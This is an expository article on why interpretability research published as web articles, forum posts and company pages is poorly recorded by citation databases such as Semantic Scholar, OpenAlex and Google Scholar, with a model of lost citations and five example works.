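# Interpretability research published as blog posts, forum posts and web threads, and why citation databases miss it

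## Where interpretability research is published and what citation databases are for

Interpretability research studies how neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI systems, compute their outputs. A citation database is a searchable catalogue of research documents and the citations between them. The main ones here are Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Their builders designed them for papers, which have a fixed title, a fixed list of authors and a bibliography at the end. A good deal of interpretability research was instead published as web pages, on the site of an online journal, on company sites and on discussion forums. Some of this work is central to the field. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) lists eleven milestones of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to translate a network's inner computations into algorithms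 a person can follow. At least three of the eleven first appeared as web articles.

### What a citation database stores

Suppose a nutritionist studies how much salt bakers put in bread. She uploads her manuscript to a public server as a preprint, meaning that no journal has reviewed it yet. In machine learning, the usual server is arXiv. Later a journal accepts the paper and registers a DOI for it, a permanent identifier that stays the same if the journal moves its website. The agency that issues the DOI also keeps the paper's title, authors and date. A citation database then adds an entry for the paper, called a record. When a second nutritionist cites the paper, the database adds a citation link from the new paper's record to the old one's. The number of links pointing to a paper is its citation count, which is now one for the first nutritionist's paper.

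The second nutritionist also cites a report that a bakers' association put on its website. The report is grey literature, which means research published outside journals, conferences and academic publishers. If the database has no record for the report, it can't link the reference to one, so the report's citation count stays at zero no matter how many people cite it.

People use citation databases to find earlier work, judge a paper's influence, trace an idea to its source and measure how fast a field is growing. A missing record harms all of these uses, and the harm is hard to notice because search results don't show which documents are missing.

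### Distill and its Circuits thread

Distill was a web journal for machine learning that operated from 2016 to 2021, according to Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*. Its articles often contained diagrams that readers could manipulate. In one diagram, the reader hovers over a network to see its attention move across stored values.

Under Distill's stated procedure, anyone could submit an article by writing it in HTML, placing it in a repository on GitHub (a site for hosting code) and emailing the editors. An editor checked whether the article fitted the journal, then brought in outside reviewers. These two stages took roughly one to four months together, and readers could continue to raise problems after publication. For published articles, the journal made the whole exchange with the reviewers public. Its high standard of presentation kept the journal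 small. Distill (2018) reported that it had published twelve papers and that its volunteer editors spent 20 to 80 hours helping with a single article.

Distill's editors tried to make the journal easy for libraries to catalogue. They registered it with Crossref, an agency that issues DOIs, and its articles appear in Google Scholar. *Information for Archivists & Librarians*, a page on Distill's site, explains that the editors sorted articles into monthly issues and yearly volumes, although each article went online as soon as its review ended. They also rejected anything substantially the same as work formally published elsewhere, because they did not want Distill to look like a companion blog for arXiv papers. As a result, a Distill article usually has no preprint that a database could record instead, so the database has to record the web page or leave the article out.

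In March 2020 the journal opened the Circuits thread, which ran until April 2021. Its contributors studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with about 10,000 neurons, and tried to work out what each neuron detects and how the connections combine them. A circuit, in this usage, is a small group of these detected features and the weights that link them. Distill argued that this work was best suited to short papers, each on one circuit or one family of features, which is a small and unusual topic for a machine-learning paper. The thread therefore collected nine short articles, with critical comments from outside experts. Contributors proposed articles in an open Slack channel. Earlier authors in the thread decided which to include, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements. The editors asked readers to treat everything in the thread as early exploratory research. The recommended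 citation for the whole thread is awkward to catalogue because it lists every participant alphabetically and may gain names as the thread grows.

### Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread

Distill stopped taking submissions in July 2021. The editors gave burnout among the volunteers as one reason (Distill, 2021). They had also stopped believing in the journal's founding idea, that a journal's name would win academic credit for unusual formats. They had found that open-minded institutions took good web articles seriously wherever they appeared, and that conservative institutions ignored them either way. They now recommended self-publication for most articles.

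Several of the Circuits researchers had by then moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and they followed this advice. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a website that opened in December 2021, continues the project with transformers, the type of network behind language models. Its introduction explains that the team created the site for work it would previously have submitted to Distill. The authors are mostly Anthropic researchers, though the introduction allows for collaborations with other institutions. It describes no formal outside review.

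Some texts on the site are long interactive articles structured like papers, such as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), both on Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's list of milestones. Others are exercises, videos or descriptions of software. Since May 2023 the site has also carried "Circuits Updates", nominally monthly collections of small results. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) asks readers to treat these results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper", and adds that the team will probably never write papers about some of them, which would leave the update as their only publication.

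### The Alignment Forum and LessWrong

The AI Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, is a discussion site for research on keeping powerful AI systems in line with human values, including interpretability research. By 2021, several hundred researchers had written about two thousand posts there, according to the forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Between 50 and 100 members could post without review. Everyone else's submissions enter a queue, and the forum promises a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection. While they wait, submissions are already public on LessWrong, an older and larger forum on reasoning and AI that shares the Alignment Forum's database. An accepted post therefore has two web addresses.

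Membership in the Alignment Forum is hard to get, even for people who do this research professionally. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student working on interpretability describes applying twice in 2020 and never hearing back. An administrator explained in the same discussion that the Forum does not answer applications and consults them only when it next sends invitations.

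LessWrong has a lower threshold for posting. Anyone can submit, but moderators read every newcomer's first post or comment before it goes live, and the site warns that it holds new users who write about AI to a particularly high standard. Readers then vote posts up or down, and the votes of well-regarded users count for more. The Alignment Forum's own description calls such voting "peer review", in quotation marks. The quotation marks are warranted, because votes show that readers found a post worth their time but not that anyone checked the experiments.

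The Forum accepts posts in almost any form. Its rule of thumb is that a thought worth raising with a colleague in the lab is worth posting, so a finished study may appear beside a half-page conjecture.

### Company pages and personal sites

Companies other than Anthropic run research pages too, including Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability and whose articles look much like papers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* has co-first authors, a correspondence address, a methods section and equations. It takes a method from two Transformer Circuits articles and tests it on a small language model's ability to complete a date range with a later year. But its central figure is an interactive graph that does not load on a phone, its references are pop-up notes with links, and it leaves the training details to "a subsequent post". All three articles were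 published only on the web, and the citations between them appear only in the code of a web page.

Researchers can publish on personal and single-project sites without anyone else's approval. Distill's editors gave the example of David Ha's article on world models, which has its own website built with Distill's free template. They liked this arrangement because a stand-alone site doesn't belong to any one laboratory, so authors from several institutions can share it on equal terms.

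### Why researchers chose the web

Speed comes up in almost every account. A forum post is public within minutes. Distill's editors argued that authors get faster and more useful comments by asking colleagues than by waiting for a journal's overworked reviewers, because authors are motivated to speed up the process.

Interactive figures were the second attraction, and probably the decisive one for the Circuits group. arXiv would have offered both speed and a neutral venue, but Distill's editors noted in 2021 that it supported only PDFs. A researcher with an interactive article could write a second, static paper to collect academic credit, but the editors complained that these "proxy papers" multiply the effort.

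The forums also had an existing audience, which no conference offered for small results. Someone who posted a preliminary result on the Alignment Forum could expect comments from people working on the same problem, and newcomers could learn the field by reading the discussions.

The last reason is that some people in the alignment community argued against publication altogether, because insight into how models work would help others build more dangerous ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, cite Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) for this position and note that others in the same community wanted more contact with academics. The argument is a reason to keep a finding private or limit its reach, but a much weaker reason to post it on a public forum, where anyone can read it. At most, it explains why an author who had already posted there would see no need to submit the work to arXiv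 or a conference.

### Two communities that did not read each other

Saphra and Wiegreffe's history shows that the choice of venue hurt researchers in natural language processing (the academic field that works on language software), who had been examining what neural networks learn about language since about 2016. They held a workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018, and the field's main conference had a track for such work from 2020. They trained small classifiers to test what information a network's internal states contain, and studied individual neurons and attention patterns.

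Mechanistic interpretability started in image recognition. Chris Olah, a leading author of the Circuits thread, coined the term to distinguish this work from the then dominant method of highlighting the pixels that influenced a decision. The approach was new in image recognition, but when his group turned to language models in 2021, an established community was already pursuing much the same aims there. The newcomers were often from outside the field, and many joined because they feared that AI could threaten human survival.

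Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023, people shared most mechanistic interpretability research on blogs, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Findings rarely reached arXiv or an academic venue. Many language researchers did not know this community existed, and its members may have taken the researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest. When the community began to publish at conferences, established researchers publicly complained that the newcomers were rediscovering known results and ignoring about five years of earlier work. Credit for some methods, including activation patching, is still hard to assign.

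Two participants, both published in the older community, wrote this history from papers, forum posts and tweets. They did not count how many works appeared in each venue, so "most" is an informed judgement. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka repeat the story a year later, but they take much of it from Saphra and Wiegreffe, so they add little independent support. The claim that many academics did not know of the work is easier to believe than any exact share would be, because the complaints that followed are on record.

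### The venues in 2026

Distill is still online but closed to submissions. The Transformer Circuits Thread is active. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's news feed, lists 13 items for 2024, 19 for 2025 and six for 2026 up to 6 July. Eight of the 2024 items, seven of the 2025 items and two of the 2026 items are "monthly" updates, so longer articles and notes now make up more of the output. Two of the 2025 items link to Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Both forums still accept posts. Goodfire's *Research* page shows five new items between 14 May and 11 June 2026, some of them marked as link posts.

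Far more work now also goes through academic channels. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe mechanistic researchers submitting to the general machine-learning conferences and founding a workshop at one of them, ICML, in 2024, though still mostly avoiding the specialised language venues. Their own bibliography includes a mix of formats. It lists *Toy Models of Superposition* as an arXiv preprint and *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential 2023 Anthropic article, as a blog post. The follow-ups it lists to that article include preprints, a workshop paper and a release of trained models cited as a tweet.

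Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a subscription database of selected journals and proceedings, for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". They found three publications for 2022, nine for 2023 and 23 for 2024. These figures are rough, because the paper elsewhere gives a total of 24 for the phrase, which is less than the sum of the three years, and because a phrase search misses papers that use other words. The counts clearly rise, but they are implausibly low for a field in which one company alone posted 13 items on its website in 2024. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka attribute this partly to authors who do not use the term and partly to the blogs and forums, whose contents, they write, are "not listed in research databases". That claim is too broad, since Distill's articles have DOIs and appear in Google Scholar. Whether a particular web page has a record depends on how documents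 enter the database.

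## How a document enters a database and how a reference becomes a citation link

A citation database creates a paper's record and links its references to other records in separate steps that use different data. Either step can fail while the other succeeds. The nutritionist's preprint on salt in bread could have a good record even if the database has no information about the works she cites.

Semantic Scholar, run by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, is the large database where it is easiest to follow how documents enter and how references become citation links, because its builders have published an account of the software. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 205 million paper records and 2.4 billion citation links as of January 2023. The team calls the paper a living document, and *Research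 Paper (Preprint): The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Price, 2025) drew attention to a second version in April 2025.

### Creating the record

Semantic Scholar takes in data from more than 50 sources, including Crossref, arXiv, publishers that have signed agreements, and its own crawler, a program that follows links between web pages and collects what it finds. A typical source supplies only a paper's title, authors, venue and date, often with a link to a PDF.

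The database therefore receives the nutritionist's preprint from arXiv with its basic details already organized. When the journal publishes the paper, Crossref or the publisher sends a second description. She cites a report from the bakers' association's website, but the association has no service that sends its reports' details to the database. The report can get in only if the crawler finds it and the software accepts it as a paper.

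The same paper often arrives several times, so the software has to merge the copies. A program called S2APLER first groups records with similar titles. A trained model then scores each pair in a group on how closely the titles, abstracts, authors and venues agree. To train the model, the team labeled two records as the same paper if they shared a DOI or PDF, and as different papers if they had similar titles but different DOIs or PDFs.

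When merging works, the preprint and the journal article share one record, and a citation of either adds to the same count. Merging can also let a database count citations of a web article whose authors posted a preprint under nearly the same title, by attaching them to the preprint's record.

### Reading the bibliography

The basic details a source supplies usually don't include the bibliography, so Semantic Scholar extracts it from the PDF. A PDF stores instructions for placing characters on a page, so software has to infer where each word ends and the order of the words from the characters' positions. An image-recognition model then marks regions such as figures and tables on an image of each page. Another model labels stretches of text as title, author, section header, body text or bibliography. A program then splits each bibliography entry into its parts. If these steps succeed, the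 nutritionist's reference to the bakers' report is now a structured item with an author and a title.

Kinney and colleagues write that this extraction is difficult and prone to error. Their earlier pipeline worked from plain text alone and used Grobid, an open-source program that other researchers still rely on. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026), a study of citations in language-technology papers, reports some of Grobid's failures. Sometimes the program failed to link a mention in the text to its bibliography entry, because it misread the file or because the mention was badly formatted. Other entries contained too little information to match with anything, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

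An earlier description of the same project, *S2ORC* (2019), reports that the team also processed LaTeX, the source code many authors use to typeset their papers. LaTeX is easier for software to read than a PDF because it marks the bibliography explicitly. A web page's code often marks its references too, but Kinney and colleagues don't describe a comparable step for it.

### Linking references to records

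The remaining task is to identify which record, if any, each bibliography entry refers to. Semantic Scholar compares the entry's title and authors with those of the papers in its collection and accepts close but inexact ("fuzzy") matches, because people misspell titles, abbreviate names and drop subtitles. Kinney and colleagues point out that this closely resembles merging duplicate records, but in their account the linking still used rules of thumb. They expected to eventually adapt the trained merging model to do it.

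If no record matches, as with the bakers' report, the reference produces no link. Kinney and colleagues don't describe any step that creates a placeholder record from the reference alone.

### Four ways to lose a citation

The bakers' report is a cited work without a record, but a citing work can lack one too. If the bakers' report also cites the nutritionist's paper, the database misses that citation, and her count is too low even though her paper is properly catalogued. Missing records for web research therefore affect the citation counts of ordinary papers as well as those of the web research itself.

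A document can also have a record but no reference list, so the database shows citations to it but none from it. Publishers have caused much of this problem. *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources* (2020) found 116 million citation links in Scopus, a subscription database owned by the publisher Elsevier, that were missing from Crossref's open data. Of these, 107 million were missing because the citing document had no open reference list. Publishers had deposited the lists for 80 million of those links but kept them closed, and had never deposited the lists for the other 27 million. Semantic Scholar's *Frequently Asked Questions*, in a copy archived in July 2023, still mentions publishers that do not share their reference data openly.

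Even when both records exist and the software has read the reference, it may find no match or pick the wrong paper. *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources* calls wrong matches in Web of Science "phantom citations", a term from an older study. Each one adds a citation to one paper's count and leaves it out of another's.

When a citation link is missing, an outsider often can't tell whether the database missed the reference or failed to match it to the cited document. *Accuracy of citation data in Web of Science and Scopus* (2019) identified the documents that references cited, then checked whether each database contained the corresponding links. Scopus lacked the link for 1.2% of 84 million references. The researchers also examined by hand 60 links missing from Web of Science and found that in 33 cases the database lacked the reference itself.

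According to the Scopus help page *How can I add missing citations?* (2025), a citation may be missing because a document is absent or a link is incorrect. Users can request a correction through a form by giving the details of the citing and cited articles. This works for an author who already knows who has cited her, but does little for a reader who is trying to find out.

Several of these problems can affect a citation from one web page to another. Goodfire's replication of a method from the Transformer Circuits Thread cites two articles on that site. To count those citations, the database would need to have records for all three pages, read the references from Goodfire's code, and match each reference to the correct article.

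### How often references go missing

Conference papers almost always have records. *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (2022) searched Semantic Scholar for the papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-technology papers. It searched by the Anthology's identifiers first, then by title where that failed, and found the right record for 98.63% of the papers.

Cited works are a more mixed group. *Towards AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2025) describes a title search in Semantic Scholar for the works cited by a set of AI papers. The search returned a usable record for 94.0% of them, though about a tenth of those records had no abstract. The study does not break down the other 6%, which could include web pages, very new papers and ordinary papers whose titles the search failed to recognise. The 94.0% figure measures only how often a record was found, which is half of what a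 citation link requires.

The closest evidence about web pages comes from software, which researchers also cite without a conventional paper. *A multi-level analysis of data quality for formal software citation* (2023) compared references to programs themselves with references to published articles about programs. Semantic Scholar lacked 36 of 157 references to programs (22.9%) but only 4 of 382 references to articles (about 1%). Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, although the 22.9% figure is uncertain because it comes from the smaller sample (95% confidence interval 16.4% to 29.5%). References to software manuals fell in between, with 5 of 45 missing.

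The citing articles had records, but these individual references were missing from them, so the format of the cited work matters even when the citing article is an ordinary paper. The researchers also noticed that Semantic Scholar sometimes added wrong information unrelated to the original reference, or entered a program's name as both its title and its publication venue. A reference to a blog post could plausibly have similar problems, because it also often lacks a journal, volume and page numbers. But the 22.9% is not a reliable estimate for blog posts, because many of them have a distinctive title and named authors, which a reference to a program may lack.

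*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024) checked a random sample of Semantic Scholar's reference lists against the papers and found both missing and wrongly assigned references. Errors seemed less common for large conferences and journals than for other publications, and more common for older papers. The researchers suspected that the extraction software had been tuned on particular kinds of document. They still trusted their results because they reported only aggregates and expected individual errors to cancel out. That assumption may be reasonable when comparing citations across conference papers, but it would be a poor one when comparing papers with web pages, because the errors would mostly affect one group.

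### Why a page without a PDF is at a disadvantage

An author whose work is missing from Semantic Scholar can ask the team to add it. Under the July 2023 rules, she first had to claim her author page and then submit a link to a publicly accessible PDF. The site did not accept requests for documents without such a PDF, for "non-academic papers" or for anything behind a login. The process after submission was automatic and took about two weeks, but it was not guaranteed to succeed.

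The same page lists reasons the software might still reject a submission. The PDF might not look like an academic paper, or the crawler might be unable to reach it. Sites built with JavaScript, which makes web pages interactive, could be hard for the crawler to navigate. The hosting site also had to be an approved source, unless the paper came from a peer-reviewed journal in the Directory of Open Access Journals. An interactive article on a company's website fits these conditions badly. Printing it to a PDF would meet the most obvious requirement, but perhaps none of the others.

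A document can have a record without a PDF. Semantic Scholar shows some records with only a title and other basic details, which Crossref can supply for a web article with a DOI, such as one from Distill. But these records have no text from which software could extract a bibliography, so their references depend on whether the publisher deposited a list. A web page with neither a PDF nor registered details lacks the usual ways to get a record and have its references read.

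### Titles, web addresses and false matches

Kinney and colleagues describe a linking step that compares only titles and authors. This suits papers, because most references to them have always lacked a web address. A reference to a web page normally includes one, and it seems to identify the source better than a title does, since it leads to a single page and different articles can have similar titles.

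Title matching can score two different documents as more alike than two versions of the same document's title. One simple measure of similarity counts the characters that two titles share in the same order, doubles that number, and divides by the total length of both titles, so identical titles score 1. Anthropic's "Circuits Updates May 2023" and "Circuits Updates July 2023" are different documents, but they share 23 characters and have a combined length of 51, so they score 46/51, or about 0.90. Anthropic's 2023 article "Towards Monosemanticity Decomposing Language Models With Dictionary Learning" is usually called "Towards Monosemanticity". The short and full titles share 23 characters and have a combined length of 99, so they score only 46/99, or about 0.46.

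Both *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* and *Towards AI-Assisted Research Writing* describe a threshold of 0.85 for title matches, although their measures may differ from the simple one used here. At that threshold, the simple measure would merge the two monthly updates and miss the shortened reference. Semantic Scholar's rules also consider authors and may handle subtitles better, so the example doesn't show how it would handle these works. Authors' names wouldn't help much to distinguish the updates, because the same team writes every one. Names may also fail to match for forum posts, because an author may post under a username and a citing paper may give the real name.

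Matching references by web address can also fail, because sites move their pages and Alignment Forum posts have a second address on LessWrong. A rule that required identical addresses would treat each of these posts as two works. The best method is probably to check for a DOI first, then a known address, and only then a similar title.

### OpenAlex

OpenAlex began in January 2022 as a free replacement for Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft had just closed. Priem, Piwowar and Orr (2022), in *OpenAlex*, explain that it inherited most of its older records from Microsoft and collects new ones from Crossref, the medical database PubMed, and repositories such as arXiv. A work doesn't need a DOI to be included, and only about half had one in 2022. Like Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex merges a preprint with its published version, and it marks the published version as the main one.

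OpenAlex differs from Semantic Scholar mainly in how it obtains references. Semantic Scholar puts much of its effort into reading PDFs, whereas Priem and colleagues describe OpenAlex as taking links from structured metadata or publishers' web pages. OpenAlex therefore depends on what publishers supply. Crossref doesn't correct the data that publishers send, so some citations are missing and others are invented. Borrego and Urbano's *OpenAlex* (2025) cites an investigation of three journals from one publisher, which found that at least 9% of the references in the metadata did not appear in the articles.

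In November 2025 OpenAlex had 271.3 million works in its standard collection, and an optional extension added 192 million records with poorer metadata. Borrego and Urbano found that 173.5 million of the standard works, or 64%, had no references. This is an upper limit on the number of missing reference lists, because some works never had references. The collection includes 3.8 million items of "paratext", such as tables of contents, and 1.7 million library guides, but these make up at most about 3% of the works without references.

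OpenAlex also discards any reference to a work it does not index. If the nutritionist cites the bakers' report and OpenAlex has no record of it, the report will not appear in her paper's reference list in OpenAlex.

OpenAlex omits some references even though it indexes the cited work. In a sample of missing references checked by hand in *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024), 39% pointed to works in the database. Journal articles were the largest group of missing references, at 34%. Websites made up 11%, but most of those came from a single publication, so the figure can't support a general estimate. Borrego and Urbano describe an article with nine references, of which OpenAlex shows five. Of the four missing references, three are to the US Department of Education and one is to a book.

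OpenAlex can record many citations to a piece of grey literature and still miss that work's own references. The most cited work without references in OpenAlex that Borrego and Urbano found is the standard reference document for R, a programming language for statistics. OpenAlex credits it with a great many citations but contains none of the nine references it lists.

### Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar

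Web of Science and Scopus select the journals and proceedings they cover, so a forum post has little chance of getting a full record. Borrego and Urbano explain that both databases store a cited work from outside their selection as a secondary entry, which registers the citation but does not appear in an ordinary search. A specialist could then find the one citation of the bakers' report, but most users would never see it. A secondary entry also has no reference list, so the report's citations of other works would not be in the database.

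This probably accounts for part of a gap that Culbert and colleagues found when they compared 16.8 million recent publications indexed in OpenAlex, Web of Science and Scopus. According to Borrego and Urbano's summary of the study, OpenAlex had 586 million references for these publications, about a fifth fewer than Web of Science (725 million) or Scopus (727 million). Culbert and colleagues still judged the databases comparable in their average number of references per source and in the share of references that led to other indexed works. The loss may not matter much for studies that only concern journal articles, but it matters more for studies of research published on the web, because the references that OpenAlex discards are those to works it doesn't index.

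Google Scholar makes references to unknown works more visible by creating an entry marked "[CITATION]" when a reference matches nothing in its collection (*Google Scholar*, 2018). The mark means that Google Scholar has no full text. Some of these entries come from library catalogues, and the rest only from the reference lists of documents that Google Scholar has already crawled. The bakers' report could therefore appear in the search results, with a citation count, even if Google's crawler had never visited the association's website.

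Google Scholar also creates a "[CITATION]" entry when it already has the cited work but a variation in the reference prevents a match. One work can then have two entries, each with a partial citation count. A "[CITATION]" entry also contains no information about what the cited work itself cites.

### Comparing the databases

The number of records in a database is a poor guide to how well it covers web research. Kinney and colleagues listed 205 million articles for Semantic Scholar, 205.2 million for OpenAlex, 84.0 million for Scopus and 83.2 million for the core collection of Web of Science. They put a question mark for Google Scholar because Google does not offer its data for download. OpenAlex is more than twice the size of Scopus by these counts, but it discards references to outside works, which Scopus keeps.

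OpenCitations, an open collection of citation data, had the strictest rule. Its original index recorded only citations from one DOI to another. This avoided the ambiguity of matching titles, but it excluded citations to or from web pages and other documents without DOIs.

| Database | Cited page has no record | Citing page has no record | Page has a record, but its references are missing | Both records exist, but the match fails |
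|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scholar | No link, and no stand-in record in the 2023 account | Its citations do not count | Likely for a page without a PDF, unless a publisher supplies the list | Fuzzy matching can miss the work or choose the wrong one |
| OpenAlex | The reference disappears from the citing paper's list | Its citations do not count | 64% of works have no references, including some that never had any | Some references to indexed works disappear |
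| Web of Science and Scopus | A secondary entry keeps the citation but stays out of ordinary searches | Its citations do not count | Very rare in Web of Science and somewhat more common in Scopus, as of 2020 | About 1% of identified references lacked a link in Scopus, as of 2019 |
| Google Scholar | A "[CITATION]" entry appears in search results with a count | Its citations do not count | Always the case for a "[CITATION]" entry | The work can gain a second entry, which splits its count |
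| OpenCitations (original index) | No link without a DOI | No link without a DOI | No links from that page | A missing or wrong DOI prevents the link |

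## How missing records and failed matches distort citation counts

Some of the four ways to lose a citation lower a work's count far more than others. The count a user sees therefore depends on both how often people cite the work and how well the database handles its format.

### A model of the count

Let T be the true number of documents that cite a work. Four rates then determine how many of those citations a database is likely to count:

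- a is the share of the citing documents that have records.
- b is the share of those documents from which the database has extracted the reference to the work.
- c is 1 if the cited work has a record and 0 if it doesn't.
- d is the share of the extracted references that the software matches to the right record.

expected count = T × a × b × c × d

Each rate applies only to citations that passed the earlier steps, so the formula still holds if failures cluster, for instance if documents with poor records also tend to have poor reference lists. The formula leaves out phantom citations, which are wrong matches that add to a count.

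Suppose 200 documents cite the nutritionist's paper on salt in bread and 200 cite the bakers' association's report. The figures in this table are invented.

| Work | T | a | b | c | d | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutritionist's paper | 200 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 | 154 |
| Bakers' report, no record | 200 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 | any | 0 |
| Bakers' report, with a record | 200 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 | 86 |

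The rates a, b and d are averages over many citing documents, and the database usually counts some of those documents. If it misses a tenth of them, the count falls by a tenth. But all 200 citations of the bakers' report depend on the same record. Without that record, the database can't link any of them, and it couldn't link 5,000 either. Users find no entry for the report, not even one showing zero citations.

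If the report had a record, it would get 86 citations, a little over half the paper's count, even though both were actually cited the same number of times. The gap remains because, in the example, more of the report's readers publish on websites that have no records, and they write its title in different ways.

An analyst who knew the rates could correct for this kind of shrinkage by dividing 86 by 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.80, which gives roughly 200. The same method can't correct for a missing record, because the formula gives zero for every value of T.

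Failed matches can have almost the same effect as a missing record. If a database lists a work under a title that nobody uses, every reference to it fails to match, and its count can end up near zero even though the record exists. The reverse can happen in Google Scholar, where a "[CITATION]" entry can give a work a count without an ordinary record.

### Estimating the rates

Nobody appears to have published all four rates for interpretability research. The software-citation study described earlier provides rough estimates of b in Semantic Scholar. At the rates it found, and with no other losses, Semantic Scholar would count 99 of every 100 citations to an article and 77 of every 100 to a program.

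*Is Semantic Scholar suitable for enriching references in OpenAlex?*, an analysis by Göttingen's university library (SUB Göttingen), suggests a way to estimate c and d together. It compares the two databases on about 37.5 million journal articles from 2015 to 2023, and distinguishes the total number of references in an article from the number of "source references", those that link to another record in the same database. Dividing the number of source references by the total gives c × d, averaged over everything the articles cite. To count the source references in Semantic Scholar, the analyst had to run a script over a dataset of about a terabyte. OpenAlex stores only source references, so the number of references it failed to link can't be calculated from its data alone.

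An average c of 0.95 means that one cited work in twenty loses its entire count at this step and the other nineteen lose nothing. An average over journal articles would be a poor estimate of c for web pages, because journal articles mostly cite other articles.

OpenAlex may have improved b since its builders described the database in 2022. *How it's built* now describes extracting reference lists from PDFs of open works as well as from the metadata that sources supply, so an arXiv paper with no deposited reference list could still contribute citations. But a cited web page without an OpenAlex record gains no citations from better extraction.

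### Five interpretability works

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how to break a small language model into parts whose effects add up. It appeared on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread on 22 December 2021. Its heading lists 25 authors, a date and an affiliation, but no DOI or arXiv number. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a second network to pull thousands of readable features out of a one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. It appeared on the same site on 4 October 2023 and is also web-only.

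*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) is about how a network can represent more features than it has neurons. It appeared on the Thread on 14 September 2022. The arXiv version followed a week later, with the number 2209.10652 and a DOI from DataCite, a registration agency like Crossref.

The fourth work in the comparison is *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, which introduced the Circuits thread in Distill in 2020. Its Distill DOI also appears in its record in the ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine-learning papers. The fifth is a 2020 LessWrong post, "interpreting GPT: the logit lens", by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist. It describes a way to read off what a language model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer, and papers still use the method.

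| Work | Venue | Permanent identifier | Record or entry found | Citation count found by 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Mathematical Framework* (2021) | Transformer Circuits Thread | None found | Shared bibliography only | None in any database |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) | Transformer Circuits Thread | None found | None | None in any database |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) | Thread and arXiv | arXiv 2209.10652; DOI 10.48550/arXiv.2209.10652 | arXiv | None in any database |
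| *Zoom In* (2020) | Distill | DOI 10.23915/distill.00024.001 | ML Anthology | None in any database |
| "interpreting GPT: the logit lens" (2020) | LessWrong | None found | Shared bibliography only | None in any database |

Searches up to 7 October 2026 found no readable citation count for any of the five works, so the last column doesn't mean that the counts are zero. How many citations the web-only works lose is still unknown, and the identifiers only show where losses are likely. A database can create records for *Toy Models* and *Zoom In* from their registered details, but the other three have to be added some other way.

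Data Leverage References, the shared bibliography in the table, is a list that researchers keep for their own use, with entries checked against outside databases. In a copy from December 2025, the entry for *A Mathematical Framework* has the note "Not found in external databases". This direct evidence is weak, because the note doesn't name the databases and the entry is also labeled "Not yet verified", but it fits what one would expect for a page without an identifier.

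The same bibliography shows how references to web works lose details when people copy them. Its list on language models has 61 entries, including 15 in the catch-all category "misc", which holds most of the web pages and code repositories. Twelve of those 15, including the logit lens post, have no author, compared with only one of the other 46. Software that compares titles and authors, as Semantic Scholar's does, can use only the title when the author is missing.

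### Different references to the same work

Researchers cite two versions of *Toy Models*. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) gives the arXiv number. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) also gives it, but under the name CoRR, arXiv's computer-science section. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) names the Transformer Circuits Thread as the venue and links to the web page.

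A database that matches by title and author should still link all three references to the arXiv record, because both versions have the same title and 16 authors. This includes the third reference, which doesn't mention the arXiv version. That link is good for the count, since the two versions are essentially the same work. A database that matched only by web address or identifier would link the third reference to a separate record for the web page, or to nothing.

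A reference can also mix the versions, naming the Thread as the venue but linking to arXiv. Matching by link alone would credit the preprint, while a rule that also requires the venue to match might reject the reference. The mixture is understandable, because the work first appeared in the Thread and the arXiv link looks permanent.

The software has less information to use when an article exists only on the web. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, cite both *A Mathematical Framework* and *Towards Monosemanticity* with Thread addresses. Adhikari cites *A Mathematical Framework* as "Transformer Circuits Thread, 1(1):12", which means volume 1, issue 1, page 12, but the article's heading has no such numbers. A citation tool probably produced them, since the same list cites OpenAI's GPT-2 report as "OpenAI blog, 1(8):9". The numbers make a web page look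 like a journal article, but they don't create a database record for it.

Adhikari also cites three forum posts, including the logit lens post, naming the forum but giving no web address. Software that looks for links would miss all three, but title matching could find them if the posts had records.

### Split records

A database can end up with several records for one article if it collects the article from several places and fails to merge the copies. The Thread's site serves *A Mathematical Framework* at a second address, and Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) is a company page with the same title and date that mainly consists of a button linking to the article. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) is a similar page with an abstract, but it is dated a day later than the article.

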